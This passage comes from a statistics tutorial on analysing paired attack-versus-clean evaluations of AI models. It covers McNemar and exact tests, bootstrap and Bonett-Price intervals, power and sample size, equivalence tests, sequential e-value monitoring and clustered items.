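Part of the gap comes from the standard error. McNemar's approximation divides the net change of 7 by $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.32, which is its standard deviation if the attack makes no difference. The bell-curve interval starts from the observed rise and uses $\sqrt{11 - 7^2/40}$, or 3.13. This puts the net change 2.24 standard deviations from zero instead of 2.11 and lowers the p-value from 0.035 to 0.025. The bootstrap also starts from the observed rise, because it resamples data in which the attack appears to work. Its 1.7% is a share of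 those resamples, not a p-value, though people sometimes mistake it for one.

The rest of the gap arises because the exact test is conservative. The mid-p version leads to the same conclusion as the intervals at the 0.05 level.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* for a single rate always agrees with the exact binomial test, because it contains every value that the test wouldn't reject. For 9 changes towards harm out of 11, it runs from 48% to 98%, which includes the 50% expected if changes in either direction were equally likely. Over all 40 pairs, that is a rise of between −1.0 and 26.2 points. The upper limit is lower than those of the other intervals because this calculation treats the number of discordant pairs as fixed at 11, whereas another study might find 8 or 15.

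Choosing between the Bonett-Price and bootstrap intervals is not worth much effort here. If the judge had labelled one of the nine newly harmful answers safe, the Bonett-Price interval would have run from −1.3 to 29.9 points and the bootstrap interval from 0 to 30. Any claim that depends on which side of zero the lower limit falls therefore depends on a single label. The upper limits are more robust, and they show that a rise of 30 points is compatible with the data.

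### Four changes are always enough for the bootstrap

The percentile bootstrap has a worse problem than borderline disagreement, and it is easy to prove. Suppose $k$ of $N$ pairs turn harmful under attack and none turn safe. Every difference in the data is then 0 or +1, so no resample can have a negative mean. A resample has a mean of exactly zero only if it misses all $k$ changed pairs. Each draw misses them with probability $1 - k/N$, and a resample consists of $N$ independent draws, so the probability of missing them every time is

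$$\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^N \le e^{-k}.$$

The inequality holds because $1 - x$ is never larger than $e^{-x}$. For a study of any reasonable size the two sides are close.

With $k = 4$ the right-hand side is 0.018. At most 1.8% of resamples have a mean of zero, and all the others have a positive mean, so the 2.5th percentile must be positive. Four changes in one direction therefore put the whole interval above zero, whether the study has 40 pairs or 40,000, but the exact p-value for a split of 4 to 0 is 0.125.

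For 40 pairs, with every change towards harm, the results are as follows (the bootstrap limits are those of an unlimited number of resamples):

| Changed pairs | Resamples with no change | Percentile bootstrap (points) | Bonett-Price (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 to 0 | −6.6 to 6.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0 to 17.5 | −3.1 to 17.4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 2.5 to 20.0 | −1.5 to 20.6 | 0.125 |
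| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5 to 22.5 | 0.1 to 23.7 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 5.0 to 27.5 | 1.8 to 26.8 | 0.031 |

The bell-curve interval has the same fault. When all changes go one way, its lower limit is positive whenever $k$ exceeds $1.96^2(1 - k/N)$. Since $1.96^2$ is 3.84, four changes always suffice. The Bonett-Price interval needs five changes with up to 48 pairs and six with more, which is close to what the two versions of the sign test require.

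None of the bootstrap refinements fixes the underlying problem, which is that a resample can contain only what the original data contained. If no answer turned safe in those data, the bootstrap assigns that change zero probability, even though the evaluators may just not have seen one yet.

A recent study, *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, seems to contain this case. It tested a method for correcting hallucinations, meaning details that the image doesn't support, and reports that the rate at which LLaVA-1.5-7B caught them rose by 2.96 points over 135 items. The bootstrap interval of 0.74 to 6.67 points excluded zero, but a paired sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.13. The rise of 2.96 points is 4/135, and the lower limit of 0.74 is 1/135. Four items that improved and none that got worse would produce both numbers, and an exact p-value of 0.125. The upper limit is one step higher than this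 pattern would usually give, perhaps because the researchers drew only 2,000 resamples. For the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the rise was 5.07 points, or 7/138, with an interval of 1.45 to 9.42 and a p-value of 0.017. Seven items that improved and none that got worse would explain that result, and in this case the interval and the test agree.

The researchers reported both summaries for the smaller model and called the improvement unresolved, although a reader who saw only the interval would have counted it as a success.

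### No changes at all

The first row of the table shows the other extreme, where no pairs are discordant. Every resample is then identical, and the bootstrap interval shrinks to the single point zero. Read literally, this would mean that the attack certainly has no effect, which 40 pairs cannot establish. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in real results for single rates, where the bootstrap error bars of some models collapsed to zero width on a mathematics competition with 15 problems.

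This collapse matters because it happens most often when an attack has a small but real effect. An interval method's *coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which its interval contains the true value. Suppose an attack truly turns 5% of answers harmful and never turns one safe. In a study of 40 pairs, the chance of seeing no change is $0.95^{40}$, or 12.9%. When that happens, the bootstrap interval is a point at zero and misses the true rise of 5 points. In a few other studies the whole interval lies above the true value, which lowers coverage to 86.8%. The Bonett-Price interval contains the true value in more than 99% of the same studies, so it errs on the side of caution.

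When the attack has no effect, the bootstrap does much better. Suppose 10% of answers flip at random, equally often in each direction. With 40 pairs, the percentile interval excludes zero in 4.3% of studies, slightly below the nominal 5%. About 60% of these false alarms come from splits of 4 to 0. The overall rate is still acceptable because studies with three or fewer flips can't produce a false alarm. For 40 pairs with up to 12 flips, the percentile interval excludes zero at exactly the splits that are significant under the mid-p test, plus 4 to 0.

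A bootstrap interval that excludes zero is less worrying than is often assumed, as long as more than four pairs changed. The greater risk is that the interval is too short, or too close to zero, when the attack does have an effect.

### What the simulations found

These calculations cover a few hand-picked situations. Two groups have run large simulations with known true values, so they could count how often each interval contained them.

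To simulate paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues drew each model's true success rate uniformly between 0% and 100%, along with a correlation between the two models' results that was usually positive. They made 100 such draws and generated 200 data sets from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They compared the bootstrap and the bell-curve approximation with Bayesian intervals, and report that all the non-Bayesian methods fell severely short of their stated coverage in small samples. The paper shows the paired results only as graphs, so there is no single percentage to quote for 30 pairs.

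In another set of runs, they fixed the two true rates to be either equal or 3 or 8 points apart. The paired bell-curve interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the rates were equal, but fell behind as the gap grew. In the calculations above, too, the simple methods had trouble mainly when there was a real effect to measure.

Arawjo's simulated scenarios are closer to attack studies, and some have very lopsided disagreements. In one, 8% of items succeed only in the first condition, none succeed only in the second, and 2% succeed in both. If we read "succeed" as "produce a harmful answer", this is an attack with a modest effect on a well-defended model. With 15 items, 29% of such data sets would contain no discordant pair, so a percentile bootstrap interval could cover the true difference at most 71% of the time.

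Across the paired yes-or-no scenarios, none of the bootstrap versions Arawjo tested (percentile, BCa, studentised, smoothed and Bayesian) reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Each paired result rests on 300 simulated studies, so an individual coverage figure could be off by a point or two, which is too little to change the overall conclusion.

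Arawjo's figures for single rates show how the problem shrinks as the sample grows. They are for one condition only, so they don't give the coverage of an interval for a paired difference.

| Items | Percentile bootstrap, synthetic data | Percentile bootstrap, real benchmarks | Wilson, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 85.5% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
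| 80 | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

The bootstrap looks much worse on the synthetic data because seven of the twelve true rates in that set were at most 10% or at least 90%. Real benchmarks have fewer such extreme rates, so the column of real results is probably the better guide for capability tests. But a model that refuses nearly everything has a harmful-response rate close to zero, and the synthetic column is the better guide for rates that extreme.

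The refined versions of the bootstrap didn't fix its low coverage. Averaged over all the synthetic single-rate settings, coverage was 82.5% for the percentile bootstrap, 82.4% for BCa, 84.9% for the smoothed version and only 74.5% for the studentised version. Anglin ran similar simulations for the accuracy of text classifiers, with 10 to 250 texts and true rates from 50% to 95%, and also found the percentile bootstrap and the plain bell-curve interval the least accurate.

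### Bayesian or Bonett-Price?

Bowyer and Arawjo agree about what to avoid, but they recommend different replacements.

Bowyer and colleagues favour a *Bayesian* interval. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before the data come in, and updates it with the data. Their paired version has three unknowns: the true rate in each condition and the correlation between them. They draw 10,000 combinations of these from the prior. For each combination, they calculate the probability of each cell of the two-by-two table, and from these the probability of the observed table. They then resample the combinations, favouring those that made the observed table more likely. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the difference between the two rates across the resampled combinations.

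A Bayesian interval has several advantages over the other methods. Given the prior, it contains the true difference with 95% probability, which most readers wrongly believe about an ordinary confidence interval. The same posterior draws also give the probability that the attack raises the harmful-response rate. If no outcomes changed in 40 pairs, the interval would still have some width, because the prior allows for unobserved changes.

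Arawjo compared this method with Bonett-Price and preferred the latter, which Fagerland and colleagues had also recommended. Bonett-Price produced fewer false alarms and had better worst-case coverage, which never fell below 90% with synthetic or real data. A third method, the May-Johnson interval, was narrower and had average coverage close to 95%, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in the worst setting.

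The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. In their main simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates and correlations from the same distributions that their Bayesian method used as its prior, so a correctly computed Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average, almost by definition. They also tried true rates that didn't match the prior, including runs in which one model's rate was always around 17%, and the Bayesian interval still approached its stated coverage at least as fast as the bell-curve one. However, they didn't compare it with Bonett-Price. Arawjo made that comparison and looked at the worst setting as well as the average. The worst setting matters to an evaluator with one attack and one model, who can't know in advance whether theirs is a bad one.

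The prior also fits attack studies imperfectly. It treats all rates between 0% and 100% as equally likely, although a safety-trained model's clean rate is usually low. It also gives more weight to positive correlations between clean and attacked outcomes, which a strong attack may weaken. An evaluator could choose a better prior, but would have to defend the choice to readers who suspect that it helped the result.

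Arawjo reports that the Bayesian paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, probably because it draws its 10,000 combinations independently of the data. As the data grow, fewer of those combinations fit, until a handful determine the interval. More draws or a better sampling scheme should fix this.

Bowyer and colleagues also regard a simpler Bayesian analysis that ignores the pairing as a reasonable alternative. For the running example, it gives an interval of roughly −2 to 36 points. But ignoring the pairing gives up much of the benefit of running both conditions on the same items.

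For a few dozen yes-or-no pairs, Bonett-Price seems the better default. Anyone can check the result with a pocket calculator from $b$, $c$ and the number of pairs, and it doesn't change with the random seed. Speed, Arawjo's other argument for it, hardly matters for a single interval, since the slowest of Bowyer's methods took 200 milliseconds. A Bayesian interval is a good choice for a team that wants to state probabilities and is willing to publish its prior.

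### When the bootstrap is still useful

Most of the problems so far come from data made up of zeros and a few ones. Resampling works better with harm scores on a scale, because the changes differ in size and the mean can take many more values. In study A from the previous section, where 20 items had a mean increase of 1.95 on a ten-point harm scale, the bell-curve interval runs from 0.3 to 3.6 and the percentile bootstrap interval from about 0.4 to 3.7. The bell-curve interval is always symmetric around the mean, but the bootstrap interval reaches further above it than below because the data contain a few large increases and only small decreases.

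The simulations partly support this. For single means on a five-point scale, Arawjo found that the percentile bootstrap had coverage of 92.1% with 15 items and 94.6% with 100. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, coverage was lower, at 86.2% and 94.0%, and fell to 37.4% in the worst setting. Some of those settings had 70% of the scores at exactly zero, much like the scores of a model that refuses most requests. The smoothed bootstrap kept its nominal coverage on paired continuous and five-point scores, but its intervals became too wide as the samples grew. Arawjo recommends other formulas for both kinds of score and offers the smoothed bootstrap as the conservative option.

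The bootstrap is also convenient for measures that have no simple interval formula. The evaluator computes the measure on each resample and takes percentiles of the results. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* does this for the share of hallucinations that remain after correction. That share is a ratio whose denominator can change between conditions, so the researchers gave a bootstrap interval and no p-value. Another example is F1, which evaluators might use to check a judge against human labels. It combines the share of truly harmful answers that the judge catches with the share of its "harmful" labels that are correct. F1 isn't an average over items, so neither the Wilson formula nor the usual standard error applies.

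Even here, Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations of F1 scores that bootstrap intervals covered the true value too rarely, while a simple Bayesian interval came close to its nominal coverage. Anglin keeps the bootstrap procedure but proposes first adding one or two imaginary observations to each cell of the table that compares the judge's labels with the human ones, then resampling as usual.

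Anglin tested this only for measures of a single classifier, but the idea also applies to paired data. Adding one imaginary pair of each discordant kind, as Bonett-Price does, removes the four-changes problem because the resamples can now contain a change in the other direction. For the running example, this gives an interval from 0 to 33.3 points. Nobody seems to have measured the coverage of this paired version, so it is more useful for checking an ordinary bootstrap result than for replacing it.

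The choice of method stops mattering once there are enough discordant pairs, which a large total number of pairs doesn't guarantee. If the example had ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, the bell-curve interval would run from 12.7 to 22.3 points and the Bonett-Price interval from 12.5 to 22.3. But in a study of 1,000 pairs with four discordant pairs, all changing towards harm, the bootstrap interval excludes zero (0.1 to 0.8 points) and the Bonett-Price interval does not (−0.1 to 0.9). An evaluator who wants to use the bootstrap on yes-or-no outcomes should therefore check the number of discordant pairs first.

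All of these intervals, including Bonett-Price, assume independent pairs. If several pairs share an image, the evaluator should resample whole images with all their pairs.

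## How many pairs are needed, and what does a null result mean?

The exact test did not reach significance on the 40 invented pairs, although the attack seemed to raise the harmful-response rate by 17.5 points. The study may have been too small. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. For paired yes-or-no outcomes, power depends on how many answers change and how unevenly they split between the two directions. Adding pairs increases power only by producing more changes.

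### Adding up the possibilities

Suppose the rates in the example were the true ones, so that the attack turns 22.5% of all similar pairs harmful and 5% safe. A new study of 40 pairs would have 11 discordant pairs on average, but it might easily have 7 or 16. To find the power, the evaluator takes each possible number of discordant pairs, multiplies its probability by the chance that so many pairs split unevenly enough for significance, and adds up the products. With $\psi$ for the true share of discordant pairs and $N$ for the total number of pairs,

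$$\text{power}=\sum_{n=0}^{N}\binom{N}{n}\psi^{n}(1-\psi)^{N-n}\times\Pr(\text{significant split}\mid n).$$

Here $\psi$ is 0.275, and 9 in 11 changes go towards harm. These are some of the terms for the exact two-sided test:

| Discordant pairs | Probability of this number | Split needed | Chance of such a split | Contribution to power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2.0% | impossible | 0% | 0 |
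| 8 | 8.5% | 8–0 | 20.1% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 11.5% | 8–1 or better | 49.3% | 5.7% |
| 11 | 14.0% | 10–1 or better | 37.9% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 10–2 or better | 62.3% | 8.0% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 12–3 or better | 71.5% | 3.6% |

The terms sum to a power of 47%, so more than half of such studies would miss a real 17.5-point rise. The mid-p test has a power of 57%.

Using only the expected number of discordant pairs instead of the sum can mislead. In this example it would give 38% power, because 11 is an unfavourable number for the exact test, while 12 would give 62%. A table by number of discordant pairs is still useful for a rough plan. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) used one to plan a comparison of refusals in *Qistas*, a protocol for testing whether language models treat social groups in Iraq alike. They had intended to use 30 pairs of matched requests. If 30% of those pairs were discordant, the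 exact test would use nine pairs and reach 80% power only if about 91% of the changes went the same way. They raised the number to 50 pairs, which lowers that share to 84%, but they still describe the test as a detector of strong asymmetries.

Simulation can also estimate power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends generating thousands of data sets from the assumed rates, running the planned test on each and counting how often it finds a significant effect in the right direction. This also works for graded scores and for tests that have no convenient formula. The free program G*Power has a built-in calculation for McNemar's test. The user enters the share of discordant pairs and an odds ratio, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains. In the example, the odds ratio is 9/2, or 4.5.

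### Choosing the number of pairs

For planning, a good approximation is usually enough. Let $\delta$ be the true rise in the harmful-response rate. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, McNemar's test needs about

$$N=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^{2}}\right)^{2}}{\delta^{2}}$$

pairs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power.

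| Rise (points) | Turn harmful | Turn safe | Discordant | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | 22.5% | 5% | 27.5% | 69 |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 77 |
| 10 | 15% | 5% | 20% | 155 |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 234 |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 15% | 469 |

The three rows for a 10-point rise differ only in how many answers change without affecting the average, yet the number of pairs needed triples. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest effect that a study would detect with a given power, usually 80%. It depends on which conditions are compared, because a study can detect a smaller difference between two conditions that rarely disagree. For 40 pairs with 27.5% discordant, it is about 23 points. The study could still detect a smaller rise, but would miss it more often.

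With 69 pairs, the full sum gives 83% power for mid-p and 77% for the exact test, so an evaluator who prefers the exact test should add a few pairs. Fagerland and colleagues calculated that, on average, the exact test needed 49 pairs to detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, and mid-p needed 43. For a 15-point difference, the exact test needed 113 and mid-p needed 104. They warn against planning a study from these averages, because the number of pairs needed depends heavily on the rates.

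Miller gives a more general formula that also covers graded scores and repeated answers:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^{2}\left(\omega^{2}+\sigma_A^{2}/K_A+\sigma_B^{2}/K_B\right)}{\delta^{2}}.$$

The two $z$ values are again 1.96 and 0.84. $\omega^2$ is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two underlying averages. The two $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much the answers to the same item vary by chance, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per item. When $K_A=K_B=1$, the bracket equals $\psi-\delta^2$ for yes-or-no outcomes, and the formula gives 63 pairs for the 17.5-point rise instead of 69. The number is lower because the formula uses the standard error under the assumed effect throughout, while McNemar's test computes its standard error as if there were no effect.

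In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. With the corrected variance of 1/12, the example needs only 727. In another example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points (12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected variance). When prompts are scarce and the model is easy to rerun, repeated answers can therefore replace some of the missing pairs. The benefit is limited because repeated answers don't reduce $\omega^2$.

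Calculators made for unpaired data can give too many or too few pairs. By default, the software library by Chandrahas estimates sample size from an approximation for two unrelated proportions. For the rates in the example, such an approximation gives about 100 pairs, which is more than necessary but safe. It is more dangerous to multiply an unpaired calculator's number per group by one minus the correlation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, shows that with three common tools, including G*Power's unpaired calculation, this gives about half of the correct number. In the example it gives 32 pairs. The calculators are correct, but the multiplication only works if their number already allows for the variance of both conditions.

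Kotawala also reports that paired planning typically needs less than half as many items as Miller's formula, which the paper mistakenly describes as unpaired. Miller's $\omega^2$ subtracts the covariance between the conditions, and with one answer per item the formula is the same as Kotawala's. The comparison still shows how many items pairing saves.

The hard part is choosing $\delta$ and $\psi$. A safety team could set $\delta$ to the smallest rise that would change its decision, which avoids having to guess the true effect. It needs data to estimate $\psi$, perhaps from a pilot study or an earlier test of a similar model. Card and colleagues found that, for one reading-comprehension benchmark, agreement between models on a validation set predicted their agreement on the test set almost perfectly. It is less certain that a new attack will behave like an old one. Repeating the clean runs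 gives at least an idea of the background noise. In the guardrail study by Zhang and colleagues, up to 28 of 100 labels flipped between two runs of the same experiment. If 28% of pairs were discordant, detecting a 10-point rise would take about 218 pairs.

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer pairs. Lee and colleagues found a rise of 44 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B on their meme benchmark. If half of the answers changed, about 18 pairs would be enough to detect it. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B the rise was 7 points, and detecting it would take about 130 pairs if 8% of the answers changed. A few dozen pairs may therefore be enough for a weakly defended model but too few for a strongly defended one.

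### A significant result from a small study is probably too large

Low power also distorts the effects that a study detects. On 40 pairs, the smallest rise that can be significant in the exact two-sided test is 15 points, from a 6–0 split. If the true rise is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least half. The mid-p test lowers the minimum to 12.5 points, which is still above the true rise.

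The average significant result overstates the effect by more than the smallest significant result does. If the attack turns 15% of answers from safe to harmful and 5% from harmful to safe, the exact test on 40 pairs has a power of 17%, and the significant results show an average change of 20 points, twice the true effect of 10 points. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the *exaggeration ratio* and recommend estimating it alongside the chance that a significant result points in the wrong direction. In this example, fewer than one in a thousand significant results would do so.

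Reporting every result, significant or not, removes this selection. If researchers publish only the significant results, readers will see attacks that look about twice as strong as they are, even if every study was honest. The next team may plan its study around an inflated figure. If it expected a 17.5-point rise and collected 69 pairs, it would have only about 46% power if the true rise were 10 points. Gelman and Carlin consider finding a plausible effect size from external information the largest challenge in these calculations, and published attack results are a doubtful source for it.

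Card and colleagues warned about this early in language processing. In their worked example, two models disagree on 10% of 500 test items, and one is truly 2 points better. The power is about 25%, and significant results overstate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the factor drops to 1.1.

They then found that for three of the smaller test sets in GLUE, a popular benchmark collection, the average reported improvement was well below the minimum detectable effect. The smallest had 147 items, enough to reliably detect improvements of about 5.3 points or more, but papers that claimed progress on it reported 1.7 on average. They estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they analysed had adequate power. Human evaluations looked no better, since 69% of those in their survey of one 2019 conference used 100 items or fewer.

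More recent work suggests that the problem persists, even with much larger tests. Kotawala reanalysed 40 comparisons between open models on four benchmarks and found that 11 had a gap too small to detect with 80% power. These included every gap of up to 2 points but none above 5 points. On a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacently ranked models in the top ten were also too small. These are capability tests, so they don't show how often attack studies are underpowered. Attack studies often look for larger effects, but with far fewer items.

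### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

Suppose another attack on 40 pairs turns three safe answers harmful and two harmful answers safe. The exact p-value is 1, the highest possible, but the attack may still work. The Bonett-Price interval for the change in the rate of harmful answers runs from −9.9 to 14.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a rise large enough to worry a safety team.

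*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories change meaning when different language models use them, handles a null result well. One comparison on 172 items found a non-significant difference of 0.009. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, more than three times as large. The paper concludes that an effect too small to detect would explain the result at least as well as no effect, and that telling the two apart would take 10 to 15 times as many items. Alseelawi and Aljumaily's protocol requires every report of "no evidence of an effect" to state the smallest effect the design could have detected.

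Stating that limit keeps readers from reading too much into a null result. To show that an attack has little or no effect, the evaluator needs an *equivalence test*. This reverses the usual burden of proof. Before collecting data, the evaluator sets a margin, for example 10 points, and treats any smaller change as unimportant. The null hypothesis is now that the true change is at least that large in one direction or the other. The evaluator tests each direction separately at the 5% level and declares equivalence only if both tests reject. An equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses 5%.)

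For the 3–2 split, the 90% Bonett-Price interval runs from −8.0 to 12.7 points. The upper limit exceeds 10, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence. The evaluator has found neither a clear effect nor clear evidence that the effect is small, which is common with 40 pairs.

The margin has to be fixed before the evaluator sees the results, because someone who has seen the upper limit of 12.7 could pick 13 and declare success. It also needs a justification, since ten extra harmful answers per hundred might be tolerable for requests about mild insults but hardly for requests about weapons. A team that worries only about increases can ignore the lower limit and check whether the upper limit of the 90% interval is below the margin.

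If the attack truly makes no difference on average and 12.5% of answers flip anyway, as in the 3–2 split, the evaluator needs about 78 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point rise, and about 310 for the same chance of ruling out a 5-point rise. With 40 pairs, the evaluator couldn't rule out a 5-point rise even if no answers changed, because the 90% Bonett-Price interval would still extend 5.5 points in each direction.

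### After zero harmful answers

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test under attack may still have a true rate above zero. If the true rate were 1%, an evaluator would see no harmful answers in 40 attacked runs about two thirds of the time.

The upper limit is the highest true rate $p$ at which zero harmful answers in 40 would not be too surprising. The probability of no harmful answers is $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this to 5% gives $p$ = 7.2%, a one-sided 95% limit. The *rule of three* estimates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of items, which gives 7.5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The two-sided exact interval (Clopper-Pearson) allows only 2.5% for the upper side, so its limit is higher, at 8.8%.

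All three figures are defensible, but a paper should state which one it uses. Each is also an upper limit on the attack's effect, since the rise over the clean baseline can't be larger than the attacked rate itself. By the rule of three, an evaluator who wants to show that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 attacked runs without a single harmful answer, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. These limits apply to prompts and attacks like the ones in the study, and a different attack may succeed much more often.

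### Power calculated after the fact

When a result isn't significant, authors or reviewers sometimes calculate power from the observed effect and attribute the result to the small sample. Card and colleagues advise against this because observed power is only a transformation of the p-value. Under the normal approximation, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and higher p-values correspond to lower power. Every non-significant study therefore appears underpowered by this measure, even a very large study of an attack that has no effect.

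The 47% power given at the start of this section was calculated from the example's observed rates, so citing it to explain the p-value of 0.065 would be circular. It is useful only for planning a new study, and only if the true rates are close to the observed ones. To interpret a finished study, the evaluator can use the confidence interval or calculate the power for an effect chosen on other grounds, such as the smallest rise that would delay a release.

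Kotawala's main measure comes close to this trap. It divides the number of items by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power, and calls a gap unresolved if the ratio is below 1. For the invented data, the ratio is 40/63, or about 0.63. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single comparison the ratio adds no information to the p-value, and presents it as a guide to benchmark size. That use is reasonable, but an unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. In one comparison between two models, McNemar's approximation gave a p-value of 0.049, although the test had only about half the items needed for 80% power.

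### Adding pairs until the result is significant

An evaluator with a 9–2 split and a p-value of 0.065 may want to run a few more pairs. If the next discordant pair is also harmful under attack, the split becomes 10–2 and the p-value drops to 0.039. But even if the attack does nothing, there is a 50% chance of that result. If the pair goes the other way, the evaluator can keep adding pairs in the hope of a better result.

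An ordinary test keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5% when it is run once, on a sample whose size doesn't depend on the results. For a single exact test on 20 discordant pairs, the rate is 4.1%. An evaluator who tests after every discordant pair and stops at the first significant result has a false-alarm rate of 10.7% by the 20th pair and 13.4% by the 30th. Card and colleagues point out that someone who keeps sampling and testing without limit will always get a significant result eventually. This practice is known as "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

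*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models understand financial charts, notes that evaluators routinely stop early because money runs out, a provider withdraws the model or they have seen interim results. Stopping early causes problems for an ordinary test when the results influence the decision to stop, but not when the budget runs out regardless of the results.

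One solution is to plan a few interim looks and divide the 5% among them. With two looks, after 40 and 80 pairs, the evaluator could require a p-value below 0.025 each time. A 9–2 split at the first look would then not count as significant, but 10–1 would. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searches for biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning, combines McNemar's test with O'Brien-Fleming spending, a more refined way to divide the 5%. This method sets a very strict threshold at the early looks and leaves most of the 5% for the last one, so an evaluator who continues to the end loses little power.

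Another solution lets the evaluator check the results after every pair and stop at any time. The evaluator bets against the null hypothesis, starting with a stake of 1. The stake is multiplied by 1.6 whenever a discordant pair turned harmful under attack and by 0.4 whenever one turned safe. Ties leave it unchanged. If the attack does nothing, both directions are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies to this kind of monitoring, the chance that the stake in a fair bet ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore declare an effect as soon as the stake reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% no matter when the study stops.

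The multipliers come from a guess, made before the study, that 80% of changes will go towards harm. Dividing this by the 50% expected under the null hypothesis gives 1.6, and dividing the remaining 20% by 50% gives 0.4. A poor guess reduces power but doesn't cause extra false alarms. Statisticians call the running stake an *e-value* or *e-process*. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a test built from such ratios is equivalent to a sequential test by Abraham Wald, without the lower boundary for accepting the null hypothesis.

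For the 9–2 split, the stake is $1.6^{9}\times0.4^{2}$, or 11.0. That isn't enough, but the evaluator may now add pairs without invalidating the test. Two more changes towards harm would bring the stake to 28. This bet can detect only an increase in harm. To cover both directions, the evaluator can put half the stake on the mirror-image bet, and would then need a split of 12–2 instead of 11–2.

A test that lets evaluators stop at any time needs more data. In Kotawala's reanalysis of the 12,032-question test, a continuous-monitoring version needed 2.15 times as many items as a test with a fixed sample size. If the evaluators can run only 40 pairs and will run all of them anyway, the fixed test is the better choice. If they might extend the study, they should choose a sequential method before the first run, because an ordinary p-value can't be corrected once they have used it to decide whether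 to continue.

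## How many of the pairs are independent?

All the tests and intervals so far treat the 40 invented pairs as independent. Suppose the evaluators built them from only 10 images and wrote four prompts for each. If one altered image stops the model from refusing, the model gives harmful responses to all four of that image's pairs. The fourth pair then adds less information than a pair with a new image would. Statisticians call a group of related items like this a *cluster*.

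### The design effect

The loss depends on the *intra-cluster correlation* $r$, which in a paired study is the correlation between the within-item differences of two pairs that share an image. Sharing an image doesn't matter if $r$ is 0, but if $r$ is 1, all pairs with the same image give the same difference, and the evaluators effectively have 10 observations.

The variance of a sum contains one variance term for each pair and one covariance term for each link between two pairs. With $m$ pairs per image, every pair has $m-1$ such links, and each adds $r$ times the variance $\sigma^2$ of a single difference. For $n$ pairs in total,

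$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. With four prompts per image and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1.9, so the 40 pairs carry as much information as 40/1.9, or about 21, independent ones. The standard error rises from 7.8 to 10.8 points, and the bell-curve interval for the 17.5-point rise widens from (2.2, 32.8) to (−3.6, 38.6) points. The required sample size is also multiplied by the design effect, so detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 131 pairs instead of 69.

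| Images | Prompts per image | Pairs | Equivalent independent pairs ($r = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 31 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 21 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 13 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 31 |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | 16 |

Adding prompts helps less and less. With $G$ images, the equivalent number of independent pairs cannot exceed $G/r$, which is 33 for ten images and 17 for five.

The correlation varies a lot between data sets. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) studied hundreds of thousands of lines of code from just over a hundred software projects. Allowing for correlation within projects made the confidence intervals of 15 effects 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and only six effects stayed significant. One p-value rose from below $10^{-100}$ to 0.22. With thousands of lines per project, even a tiny correlation produces a very large design effect.

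Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, found almost no clustering. They asked vision-language models 500 yes-or-no questions about images, using two answer formats, and resampled whole images with all their questions. One small model's accuracy fell by 20 points between the formats, with an interval of 12.8 to 27.2. Treating the 500 questions as independent would give 13.0 to 27.0.

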